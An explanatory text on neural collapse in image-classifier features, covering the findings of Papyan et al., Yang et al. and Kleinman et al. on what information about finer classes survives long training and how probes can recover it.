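When the labels are mostly correct, long training can make the last layer's features very simple. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets. They kept training well after the networks classified almost every training image correctly, and found a pattern they named neural collapse.

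The feature vectors of training images in the same class move closer and closer to their average, the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart. With *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches

−1 / (C − 1)

This gives an angle of 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. No arrangement with equal angles can spread the means further apart. The readout's weights also line up with the class means, so the network ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

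After complete collapse, a linear probe can classify every training image correctly, so the gap for the training labels is zero on those images. The gap is also zero there for any label that groups the classes. Three equally spaced class means form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any subset of the corners of such a shape from the rest. Odd-numbered and even-numbered classes would therefore be linearly separable, unlike odd and even months on a circle.

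The gap may not disappear on test images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. It also describes settings in which more collapse on the training images was associated with worse performance on test images and on new tasks.

Complete collapse would also erase every distinction within a class. If all photographs of dogs had the same feature vector, no probe could distinguish one breed from another. Real networks only approach this state, and the small differences that remain can carry a lot of information.

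In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 to predict only the pair. The features collapsed into five clusters by the usual measures, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The researchers used a clustering method to find these smaller clusters without the original labels, then trained a linear probe to predict them. The probe was more than 93% accurate on the original ten classes, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

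This structure was still visible after 1,000 epochs of training. It also appeared in DenseNet, another image network, but not in VGG. The network separated the merged classes less well when they were similar. In two-dimensional plots of the features, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. But such plots discard most of the dimensions, so a probe on the full features might still have told these classes apart.

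### Information that training adds and later removes

In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020), Kleinman, Achille and colleagues tracked similar distinctions with a small nonlinear head. At each stage of training, they estimated usable information in bits from the head's log loss on test data.

Researchers trained a ResNet-18 to tell even-numbered CIFAR-10 classes from odd-numbered ones, a label with 1 bit of entropy. Identifying an image's class among all ten takes 3.32 bits. The usable information about the ten classes first rose, although the network never received those labels. Around epoch 100 it began to fall, until the head could extract no more than the 1 bit in the even-or-odd label.

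The information about the ten classes rose and then fell only under some training settings. It rose but did not fall back with batches of 512 images, or with an initial learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. On CIFAR-100, there was no clear rise and fall with the main experiment's settings.

The network's starting weights also mattered. In a simpler task, small networks had to point left or right depending on the main colour of a checkerboard. By the end of training, the last layer contained almost no usable information about the colour itself. But when Kleinman and colleagues first trained the networks to output the colour and then switched them to the left-or-right task, some of that information remained.

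The CIFAR-10 results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who could still recover the original classes from a ResNet-18 after collapse. But Kleinman and colleagues merged five classes into each group, while Yang and colleagues merged two. The training settings also differed, and Yang and colleagues found that the learning rate and weight decay affect how much of the fine structure survives.

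The head itself may be another reason. After collapse, the differences within a group are tiny compared with those between groups, so a probe needs large weights to use them, and a head trained for a short time may never reach those weights. Usable information would then seem to disappear even though a well-fitted linear probe could still recover it. Kleinman and colleagues used only the nonlinear head, so their results can't show whether this happened. Rescaling the features at each checkpoint so that they vary equally in every direction, then training both probes, would show whether the information had really gone.
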